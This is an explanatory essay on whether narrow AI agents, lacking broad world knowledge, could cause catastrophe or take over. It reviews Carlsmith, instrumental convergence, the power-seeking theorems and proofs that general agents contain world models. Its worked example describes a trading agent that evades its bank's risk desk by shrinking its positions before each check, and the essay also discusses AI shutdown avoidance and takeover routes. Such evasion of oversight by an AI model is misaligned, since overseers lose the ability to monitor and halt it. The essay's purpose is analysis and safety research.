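# Whether narrow AI agents can cause catastrophe without broad knowledge of the world

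## The question and the terms it depends on

A *narrow system* is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that developers build and train for a fixed set of tasks in one domain, such as playing Go, trading shares or guiding a missile. A *general system*, such as a large chatbot, handles many kinds of tasks, including ones that nobody specifically trained it for. Most writing on how AI could cause a catastrophe concerns general systems, usually ones far more capable than people. A less studied question is whether a narrow system that acts on its own could do comparable harm with almost no information about anything outside its domain.

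The answer matters for law. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should block smarter-than-human systems that are both general and autonomous, and encourage AI tools that are narrower or easier to control. How much such a policy protects people depends on how dangerous the narrow systems are.

### Agency, generality and capability

People often call one AI system more "advanced" than another, but the word conflates at least three properties. *Agency* is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out sequences of actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. *Generality* is the range of tasks it can handle. *Capability* is how well it performs the tasks it attempts.

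A trading bot that buys and sells shares all day on its owner's account has a good deal of agency, since no person approves each order, but almost no generality. Its agency doesn't depend on its capability, so a bot that loses money every day has just as much agency as one that makes a fortune. AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is as narrow as the bot and extremely capable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, classes it as superhuman because it predicts structures more accurately than the best scientists. Yet it has almost no agency, because a researcher enters the sequence, reads the result and decides what to do next.

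A chatbot that only answers questions is very general but has little agency. Giving it a web browser, a password and a long task makes it an agent without any retraining. Broad systems can also be mediocre. The "Levels of AGI" table, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, places the ChatGPT of 2023 at the lowest level of general AI, roughly equal to an unskilled person, and the chess engine Stockfish at the highest level of narrow AI, above every human player.

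*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats agency as observable behaviour. A chess program has agency if its play keeps heading towards checkmate whatever the opponent does, whether or not it wants to win.

People use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted meaning for "AI agent", and the companies that sell agents define the term differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which would include the trading bot. Anthropic uses the term only for systems in which a large language model, the type of network behind chatbots, directs its own work, which would exclude the bot. Readers who have Anthropic's definition in mind will find the idea of a narrow agent odd.

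*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes the properties more carefully, scoring systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is a system's freedom from outside direction, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. Goal complexity reflects how many subgoals it must identify and balance. Efficacy combines how much it can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people.

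| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are the two authors' judgements, not measurements, and the systems date from early 2025 or before. The car in the bottom row can only drive, yet it ranks above a chatbot with tools on autonomy and efficacy, and below it only on generality.

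### World models and world knowledge

A *world model* is a representation that predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. Formally, the environment is in some state *s*, such as the position of every piece on a board or the speed of every car on a road. When the agent takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state *s′*. The new state may depend partly on chance, so researchers write it as a draw from a probability distribution, *s′* ~ *p*(· | *s*, *a*). A world model is an estimate of *p*, or of the parts of it that matter for the task. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) explains that an agent can use such a model to evaluate actions before taking them. The agent lists candidate moves, predicts where each would lead, compares the predicted outcomes with its goal and carries out the most promising move.

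The word "world" is misleading here because the environment being modeled may be tiny. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) requires a world model only to predict how "task-relevant aspects of the environment" may evolve, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also says the aim is not to reproduce the world exhaustively. A chess engine has a perfect model of chess, because the rules determine exactly which position follows any legal move, but that model doesn't include the electricity supply or the tournament hall. A program that balances an electricity grid might predict, second by second, how current will shift if a line fails, yet have no representation of the hospital at the end of the line or the engineer who could take the program offline.

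*World knowledge* is the broad information that narrow agents lack: facts about people, institutions, technology and nature, beyond any single domain. A chatbot has a great deal of it, even if it cannot act on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term *strategic awareness* for a model of what gaining or losing power would bring about. Some agents have no world model even of their own domain. Lassiter and Bent describe "reactive" agents, which follow fixed rules linking a condition to a response, as a thermostat does. A purely reactive agent can cope only with situations its designers anticipated.

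Narrow agents can acquire their skill through *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. For the trading bot, the reward might be profit. Over millions of simulated trades, training strengthens whatever choices tended to come before a gain. The type of company whose shares are traded affects the result only if it is reflected in the numbers the bot receives. A system can therefore become very good at a task without being given, or needing, an explanation of what the task is for. Developers also use reinforcement learning on chatbots, so the method does not itself make a system narrow.

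### Reach

A kitchen timer connected to a bomb will kill everyone in the room when it reaches zero. The timer has no model or knowledge of the world and almost no agency. It is lethal because people built the bomb and connected the timer to it.

*Reach* is what a system is connected to and permitted to act on, such as accounts, networks, machines or weapons. It depends more on how the system is installed than on its software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. Both could run the same code. Some definitions of agency include reach. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026), for example, describes agency as a capacity to act upon the world. Separating reach from agency is more useful for judging danger, because an operator can quickly change a system's reach by granting or revoking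 a password.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls much the same thing an AI's "affordances". Its example of the lower limit is a person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot act on the world however intelligent they are. At the other extreme, the danger depends on how much hardware a system can affect and how powerful that hardware is. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a computer virus would have to infect very many ordinary machines to threaten the whole globe, but only a few nuclear control systems.

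People can give a system its reach, as they did with the timer, or the system can extend its own reach, for instance by breaking into other computers or persuading someone to open an account. The timer can't do the latter, even to stop someone from cutting the wire. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that even a program on a sealed test computer has a little reach through the people who read its output. Internet access widens that reach enormously.

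### Four sizes of harm

"Catastrophe" covers events that differ by many orders of magnitude. It helps to separate four of them.

The smallest is *serious but local* harm, such as a market crash, a regional blackout or a massacre. People may well call such events catastrophes, both in law and in ordinary speech. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above $1 billion.

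A *global catastrophe* is worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover, such as a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population. Definitions vary in the literature, and Turchin and Denkenberger use the term only for outcomes that end in human extinction or the end of civilisation.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A catastrophe from which humanity could recover is not existential, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes the same distinction. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* gives the best-known definition, which is extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. Some details of the definition are unsettled. For example, the rival definitions that Greaves (2023) surveys in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* differ over whether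 the loss should be measured in potential or expected value.

Finally, a *takeover* is an existential catastrophe in which AI systems gain lasting control against human resistance. The systems must defeat the people trying to stop them and keep defeating them, which other existential catastrophes don't require. For example, someone might use a narrow design tool to make a virus that kills everybody, without any AI system gaining control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another route to existential catastrophe without a takeover, in which many smaller AI-related disruptions wear down society's ability to cope until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

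A fair amount of the disagreement over narrow systems comes from people having different catastrophes in mind. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, lists bioweapons, large-scale cyberattacks and dirty bombs as dangers that don't require general intelligence, but grants that loss of control over AI does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says narrow systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. These claims are compatible, because mass death does not require an AI system to escape human control.

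The difference in the size of the harms explains only part of the dispute. Turchin and Denkenberger think that a narrow AI virus infecting billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous robots might cause human extinction. Kasirzadeh describes the standard picture of sudden AI catastrophe in terms of general or superhuman systems, but says it would apply equally to extremely capable narrow systems that nobody could control. Both claims concern the largest harms, so anyone who thinks broad understanding is necessary would have to reject them or explain them away.

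### Training compute

One way to regulate AI is to limit the amount of arithmetic used to train it. A neural network is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, scores the output, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this a huge number of times. Every step consists of additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or *FLOP*. The total number of FLOPs used in training is the system's training compute.

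Aguirre puts the figure for models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini at roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If eight billion people each did one sum every five seconds without a break, they would do about 5 × 10¹⁶ sums a year and need between 200 million and two billion years to reach that total.

A *training compute cap* is a legal limit on the number of FLOP that may be used to train an AI system. (Aguirre also proposes separate limits on the computation used to run systems.) A cap is attractive because FLOP can be counted and because, for a given design, more training compute reliably improves scores on well-defined tests. Training compute is less closely linked to real-world ability, since better data or algorithms can produce the same skill with less compute, and extra tools or longer computation during use can add skill after training. A cap also applies regardless of a system's domain or reach,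 so a trading bot and a chatbot with the same FLOP count are treated the same.

### The two positions

One side argues that a system that is superhuman in one domain can cause catastrophe if people can be hurt through that domain, however little it knows about anything else. Transformer makes the same point with an analogy: "A toddler with a gun can still be deadly." Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a computer virus that excels at finding software flaws and writing deceptive emails. It can use some language and adapt somewhat to its surroundings, but has nothing like general human intelligence. It spreads because vulnerable machines are everywhere, and how much damage it does depends on what those machines control. A state or a criminal may give it its purpose, or it may have none, as when a weapon built for one enemy accidentally spreads to the rest of the world.

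Others hold that only a system that understands the wider world can defeat human resistance. People respond to an attack by disconnecting machines, changing passwords, calling in the army and cooperating with former rivals, and a system that cannot represent these responses cannot plan around them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a rogue AI might plan and gather resources, then gain influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally disempower humanity, perhaps with engineered bioweapons. Most of that work involves dealing with people, across many domains and over a long period. On this view, developers who keep skills such as persuasion and hacking out of a narrow system can be strongly confident that it will not escape human control by itself, even if it is superhuman at its own job. The paper allows for two exceptions. Several narrow agents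 with complementary skills might collude, or a single agent might find a way to build a more capable version of itself.

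## Conceptual arguments about whether takeover requires broad knowledge

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) contains the most careful version of the idea that a takeover needs a broadly informed system. The report, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that some AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith put the chance at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. His argument required him to describe the dangerous systems precisely, and most narrow systems don't fit the description, although he did not set out to show that they are safe.

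### Carlsmith's three conditions

*Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. He sets a lower standard than "human-level AI" or superintelligence, so a program that hacks better than the best humans could meet it without being good at anything else.

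*Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans for achieving objectives. Unlike a thermostat, AlphaGo qualifies because it searches through future moves before choosing one.

*Strategic awareness* is the part of Carlsmith's argument that involves broad knowledge. It means having a model of what gaining or losing power would bring about. Carlsmith suggests two test questions. One asks what the system could expect to follow if it gained extra computing power, and the other asks how an attempt to prevent people from switching it off would turn out. A strategically aware planner can answer these about as well as a person can, and it uses the answers when it plans. AlphaGo fails the test because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too. A language model might know the answers and still fail if it doesn't use them to choose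 actions.

The combination worries him because a capable planner that understood the uses of power might work to defeat the people containing it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. Systems that don't seek power cause harm that is, in his words, "more easily limited by the power they already have", and they won't fight to keep that power when people step in. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. People in town B may suffer badly, but engineers can correct the fault. The case would be much more serious if the AI broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or blocked the engineers.

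How reassuring this is depends on how much power the system already has. A system running a regional grid could do only limited damage, but one with authority to launch nuclear weapons could kill millions through a single error before anyone stepped in. Carlsmith's reasoning therefore gives much better grounds for thinking that a narrow system won't take over than that it won't cause a global catastrophe.

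### Instrumental convergence

Carlsmith's expectation that such systems would seek power rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that the same intermediate steps serve very different goals. An agent that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it's off. More money, computing power or information would also help with most goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes the standard statement of the idea, by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom holds that attaining such things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

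An agent won't necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. A planner will never choose a route to more power if its model doesn't include that route or doesn't represent the benefit. Carlsmith therefore applies his version of the thesis only to systems with strategic awareness. For narrow systems, the question is how much a model must contain before planning with it leads to some form of power-seeking.

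### What a trading agent can and cannot plan

One example is a trading agent whose state *s* consists of current prices, the orders waiting in the market, and the shares and cash it holds. It can buy, sell, cancel an order or wait. It uses its world model to choose the sequence of actions with the highest predicted profit.

Suppose a regulator is about to restrict the kind of trading the agent does. An unscrupulous human trader might consider a bribe. The agent can't offer one, partly because none of its four actions gives money to a person. Its owner could remove that limit on its reach by letting it make bank transfers, but the agent still wouldn't plan a bribe, because nothing in *s* stands for the regulator. A payment to the regulator would appear in the model as cash that leaves and brings nothing back, so waiting would always score better.

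An engineer might add one variable, *h*, which is 1 when the bank's risk desk (the staff who watch for dangerously large positions) is about to halt the agent and 0 otherwise. The reason might be innocent, such as letting the agent tidy up its orders before a halt. From records of past halts, the model learns that when *h* is 1, a halt usually follows if the agent holds a large position at the desk's hourly reading, and that profit stops after a halt. If *h* is 1 and the agent could make $100,000 in the rest of the day, it might compare three plans. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity a halted agent earns nothing that day.

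| Plan | Chance of a halt | Profit if it keeps trading | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the large position | 90% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Hold a smaller position all day | 10% | $60,000 | $54,000 |
| Sell before each reading and buy back afterwards | 10% | $99,000 | $89,100 |

The agent picks the last plan, which any compliance officer would call evading oversight. It doesn't represent the risk desk as a group of people or know why anyone would want to halt it. It needed only one extra variable and some records of past halts. Carlsmith describes a similar result involving resources in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the agents only for hiding or finding, and they learned to seize movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place.

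This kind of agent can avoid only the shutdowns that change *h*. If a manager spots the trick and cuts the agent's network connection, *h* never changes and the agent has no plan for responding. To resist that, it would need to represent the connection and have some action that affects it. To survive a determined effort by the whole bank to shut it down, it would need to represent managers, passwords, backup servers and the police. Carlsmith says that strategic awareness comes in degrees, and an agent that kept gaining such variables would eventually have a good deal of it.

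The limit applies to planning, and reinforcement learning can get around it to some extent. Suppose an agent with no variable *h* is trained in a simulated market where halts cut off its reward. If large positions tended to come before halts, training would strengthen the habit of shrinking them at the right moments, so the agent would avoid shutdown without representing it. But training can only strengthen behaviour that the agent has tried, so an agent that never paid a regulator in training would not acquire a habit of bribery.

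### How far shutdown avoidance goes

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general result about why agents avoid shutdown, which Thorstad explains with an environment of eight states. The agent's first move can be to enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room contains further states to move between. Turner and colleagues take an assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how often each first move is best, so they don't have to assume that the agent has any particular goal.

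As a smaller example, suppose a patient agent can settle permanently in state A, state B or shutdown, each with a different reward. There are six ways to assign the three rewards, and in four of them A or B has the highest, so staying on is best. With nine alternatives to shutdown, staying on would be best in nine cases out of ten.

In the full version, the power of a state is

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · E[*V\**(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

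Here *V\** is the total reward that the best policy would collect from state *s* onwards, *γ* (between 0 and 1) sets how heavily later rewards count, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* itself, and E averages over the rewards that the agent might have. The first factor keeps the quantity finite as *γ* approaches 1. Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most shuffles of the rewards among states. Shutdown has only one future, so it ranks last in power.

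None of this requires knowledge of the wider world, so it supports the view that a very narrow agent can have a reason to avoid being switched off. Thorstad argues that takeover does not follow from this, and separates three claims that people often treat as one. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as money, would help with many goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many agents will pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many agents will pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Similarly, the trading agent pursues its own continued operation by evading its risk desk, but no plan in its model ends with control over anyone.

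Thorstad also objects to counting reward assignments. If engineers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, the same theorem would imply that most reward assignments favour entering it. The bank could try this by moving a halted agent into a simulated market with pretend money. The result would depend on whether pretend profits counted towards the agent's reward. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what would happen if they were shuffled. That is a fair criticism of predictions about unknown future systems, but it doesn't apply to the trading agent, because its reward is known to be profit and a halt ends its profit.

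*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that there is some truth in the idea that most goals make power worth pursuing. But the idea has limited predictive value because an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney argues that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Few narrow agents have such a chance. A narrow agent's actual reward and model are a better guide to what it will do than general arguments about power-seeking.

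Broad knowledge might also make some systems safer. Thorstad points out that many vivid examples of badly specified goals involve very simple systems, and that language models understand a great deal about what people care about. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI chatbot, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and it refused, citing the harm. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do. Still, the trading agent could not even give that answer. Its model has no variable for the pensioners whose savings it might wipe out, so it cannot weigh their losses against profit.

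### Whether one strong skill leads to the rest

A narrow system might not need strategic awareness at the start if it could use one exceptional skill to gain others. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* names six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises their uses.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
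|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and getting people to release it |
| Hacking | Stealing money and computers, and escaping control |
| Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

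Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. A program that can hack better than any individual expert doesn't qualify if the world's security teams, with their own software, can keep up with it.

Hacking looks like the easiest of these skills to convert, since an AI that can break into banks can get money and hire people who have the skills it lacks. But converting the skill takes a plan, and a system that models only software flaws, passwords and network connections can't form one, for the same reason that the trading agent can't plan a bribe. Such a system could get into a bank's server and change any number stored there. To use that access to hire people, it would have to represent that some of those numbers are account balances, and that people will do things in return for having them increased. It would then have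 to find suitable people, make them an offer and keep them from going to the police. Without leaving its domain, it can get only more machines, more computing power and more copies of itself. These could let it do damage all over the world, but they wouldn't give it a way to govern anyone.

Technology research faces a different obstacle because someone has to act on its results. A program that designs molecules might find a lethal one, but the danger depends on the laboratories and people available to make and release it.

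Skill at AI research is harder to dismiss, because a system that designs AI works on intelligence itself. Bostrom's chapter suggests that such a system could build social skills that it didn't start with. If developers rewarded a narrow design program for raising its successors' scores on a wide range of tests, the program might produce a general, strategically aware system without itself having any concept of power. If that system then took over, it would have broad knowledge, as Carlsmith's conditions require, but the narrowness of the design program would not have protected anyone.

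Readers commenting on *Superintelligence 8* debated a case very close to the trading agent. One feared that an AI trading shares could gather trillions of dollars and give its owners great power. Another replied that people would permanently close the stock markets and make buyers sign for shares in person before they let one trader become so dominant. This reply is plausible if the gains are obvious, but less so if the agent spreads them over many accounts and years. According to a further comment, even an AI limited to buy and sell orders could badly disrupt the economy by acquiring so much of it. The trading agent's model does not include responses such as closing the markets.

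Bostrom also describes a threshold of ability above which an agent could eventually take over much of the accessible universe, and *Superintelligence 8* reports that an agent strong in only a few narrow areas might pass it. This gives limited support to the idea that narrow systems are dangerous, because Bostrom defines the threshold for a "wise singleton", meaning an agent that is patient, alert to existential risks and free of opponents. Such an agent already has the foresight that narrow systems lack, and it faces none of the human resistance that would make foresight necessary.

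Kaj Sotala argues in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) that an AI needs to be superhuman only at whichever "crucial capabilities" would let it do major damage, such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. How good it has to be depends on the world's defences. According to the abstract of Sotala's full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, these capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence. Sotala distinguishes a *decisive* strategic advantage, which is enough for world domination, from a *major* one, which is enough to threaten ten million or more deaths. A narrow system might plausibly gain a major advantage. But in several of Sotala's scenarios, the AIs have to understand their situation well enough to work out when to turn on their makers, and they sometimes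 act early because they expect a rival to act first.

### People can supply the strategy

The trading agent can't bribe a regulator, but its owner can, and can pay with the agent's profits.

The main objection to Carlsmith's conditions is that capability, planning and strategic awareness need not all be in the same machine. Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that is superhuman at breaking into networks but never sets its own goals. Officers choose the targets, decide when to attack and when to stay hidden, and work out how to respond when the victims fight back. Together, the officers and the system have all three properties. If developers learn to build the capability before they learn to build strategic awareness, this danger will arrive before the danger from a single system that has all three.

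Transformer relies on the same division of labour when it describes a malicious expert who has the motive and the plan, and uses a biological model for the biology needed to develop a weapon. Transformer expects the first society-wide dangers to come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise notes that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, and that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended.

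Defenders of Carlsmith's conditions can reply that this is misuse of a tool and not a takeover, because the officers end up in control rather than the AI. Carlsmith limits his argument to systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend, and says there are other reasons to worry about AI. The distinction matters in practice because governments can deter officers, arrest them or pay them to defect. Officers can also direct only so many operations at once, and they leave evidence when they communicate with colleagues. A system that did its own planning would have none of these weaknesses. Research on making AI follow its operators' intentions would prevent some takeovers but not misuse, where the operators' intentions are the problem.

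The reply is right about the word "takeover" but doesn't show that the harm would be smaller. A group that killed everyone else, or ruled them forever, would cause an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone called it an AI takeover. Permanent rule is doubtful, since human rulers quarrel and die. The objection needs an explanation of how their control would outlast them, and narrow tools don't obviously make that possible.

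Some cases fall between misuse and takeover. The trading agent's owner could write instructions for moving to another exchange whenever one halts it, and then go to prison. The agent would keep escaping shutdown with nobody directing it, but it would be following a person's strategy, which would work only until the authorities did something the owner hadn't foreseen. Sotala describes the reverse, in which people carry out an AI's strategy. The AI officially only advises a company, but its advice has been right so often that nobody dares to overrule it. An AI whose advice could steer a whole company to dominance would need the broad model of the world that a narrow system lacks.

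### The premises each side needs

Some writers include generality in their definition of the danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites Anthony Aguirre's "danger zone", which combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. These definitions are reasonable ways to limit a subject, but they aren't evidence that narrow systems can't escape control. Anyone who claims they can't would also have to show that defeating people who adapt requires a model of their responses, and that narrow systems won't acquire one.

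An AI may not need a model of its opponents to take over. Malaria parasites have outlasted several drugs without any model of doctors, because resistant strains survive and multiply. A computer program that copied itself with variations might do the same if it had enough copies to survive losing most of them. But malaria doesn't govern anyone, and a takeover requires lasting control. An attack that is over before anyone responds also needs no model of the response, although killing people quickly is different from controlling them. Carlsmith himself warns that predictions of the form "humans use this ability for that task, so AI will need it too" have a poor record. Driving once seemed to require a broad understanding of the situation, but self-driving cars manage with little of it.

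Even leaving aside AI research, narrow systems may not stay narrow when they are combined. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with several specialised programs. One generates plans, another predicts what each plan would earn, another predicts whether human judges would consider it legal and ethical, and another divides the work into tasks. Together the programs pursue the company's long-term earnings, though none does so alone. The combination could be strategically aware even if an inspector who examined each program separately would find only narrow systems.

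It is harder to argue that a narrow system could take over by itself, because its local power-seeking would have to add up to lasting control. Every version of the trading agent stalls when people respond in a way that its model leaves out. If a person supplies the missing knowledge, that person is the one taking over, and a system that gains a broad model is no longer an example of takeover without one.

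A global catastrophe requires much less than a takeover. The system needs dangerous reach, and the harm must spread before people can contain it. Theorems about when an agent must contain a world model can't settle whether people will contain the harm in time, because that depends on how fast operators notice and what they can switch off. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separate evidence for each step: the first failure, its spread, the failure of people to stop it, and the failure to recover. A trading agent that crashes one market in five minutes is an example of only the first step.

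## What mathematical results say about agents and world models

Much of the case for the safety of narrow systems rests on the idea that nothing can achieve difficult goals in a world it doesn't understand. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this idea in *General agents contain world models*, showing that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training. But the theorem covers only agents that are good at a great many things, and the environment they model can be tiny, so it doesn't show that a system ignorant of the wider world can't be very capable.

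### The environment, the goals and the agent

Richens and colleagues treat an environment as a finite table of transition probabilities, and a world model as any estimate of that table with limited error. Each entry, *P*ₛₛ′(*a*) or *P* for short, is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. They assume the agent always sees the exact state, the probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

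The simplest goal specifies some states or actions and when the agent must reach them, which can be now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are ordered lists of these sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals in a list is its depth, *n*. A goal can also offer a choice between lists, in which case its depth is that of the longest list. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair takes five steps, the goal has depth five.

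The agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It counts as competent, with failure rate *δ*, if its chance of success on every goal up to depth *n* is at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 states that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with an error of at most

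|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time (*P* = 0.5) and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the top of the fraction is 0.5. At depth 51 the bottom is 50 × 0.9 = 45, and the error is at most about 0.105. At depth 201 the bottom is 180 and the limit falls to about 0.053, so quadrupling the depth roughly halves the limit. Even a poor agent must have a good model if its goals are deep enough. With *δ* = 0.9, the agent need only achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, yet at depth 451 the limit is again about 0.105.

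Rare events are an exception. For *P* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.1, the limit on the error at depth 51 is about 0.021, or about twice *P*. An agent could therefore meet the definition while treating a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. This is a serious gap because catastrophes often begin with rare events.

In the proof, the agent faces choices that amount to bets. Suppose a delivery robot is at the foot of a wet ramp. When it drives up, it reaches the top with probability *P* and otherwise slides into the yard. An observer asks it either to flash a green light and then reach the top at most *k* times in 100 attempts, or to flash a red light and then reach the top more than *k* times in 100 attempts. The robot has no time limit and can always get back to the foot of the ramp, so its chance of success depends only on *P* and on which light it flashes first.

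If *P* is 0.5, the two options have these chances of success:

| *k* | Green: at most *k* successes | Red: more than *k* successes |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 18% | 82% |
| 49 | 46% | 54% |
| 50 | 54% | 46% |
| 55 | 86% | 14% |

The observer raises *k* one step at a time and watches for the change from red to green. A perfect robot changes at 50. A robot with *δ* = 0.1 must change there too, because choosing the worse option at 49 or 50 would give it only 85% of the best possible success rate, and it needs 90%. Dividing 50 by the 100 attempts gives an estimate of 0.5. The theorem's limit is looser than this because it must hold for every value of *P* and *δ*. Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the opening signal uses one, so 100 attempts correspond to depth 201, and depth 51 corresponds to 25 attempts. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome fills in the whole table.

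The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. Strategic awareness, as Carlsmith defines it, requires the agent to use the information this way, so the theorem couldn't establish that an agent has strategic awareness, even if its environment included people.

They also tested the method, using a simplified version of it. Their environment had 20 states, 5 actions and random transition probabilities, with at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

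| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals barely helped with the least experienced agents, presumably because those agents had little accurate knowledge to reveal. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about *δ*, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models from the experienced ones. However, every agent in the test planned with an explicit model learned from its experience. The test therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from an agent's choices, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one. The evidence for that claim is the theorem itself.

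### Theorem 2 and immediate goals

Theorem 2 concerns agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent is perfect at every goal of this kind, we can't use its choices to put bounds on any transition probability. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A robot choosing between a ramp and a lift for its next move will take the ramp whether the chances of success are 90% for the ramp and 10% for the lift, or 51% and 50%. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then optimal, so we can't infer the effects from the choices.

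An agent that pursues only immediate goals may have a world model, but it doesn't need one to be skilled. The damage it can do depends on what it can control, since opening a valve or firing a missile can be an immediate goal.

### Randomness and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. For agents that act partly at random, the result holds if *δ* is below one half, but the guarantee is weaker. In the example with *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the limit on the error becomes about 0.19 for 25 attempts and 0.08 for 100. *δ* must be below one half because a robot that tossed a coin to choose its light would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes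 also showed that the agent only needs to master simpler goals, which offer a choice between just two lists of sub-goals.

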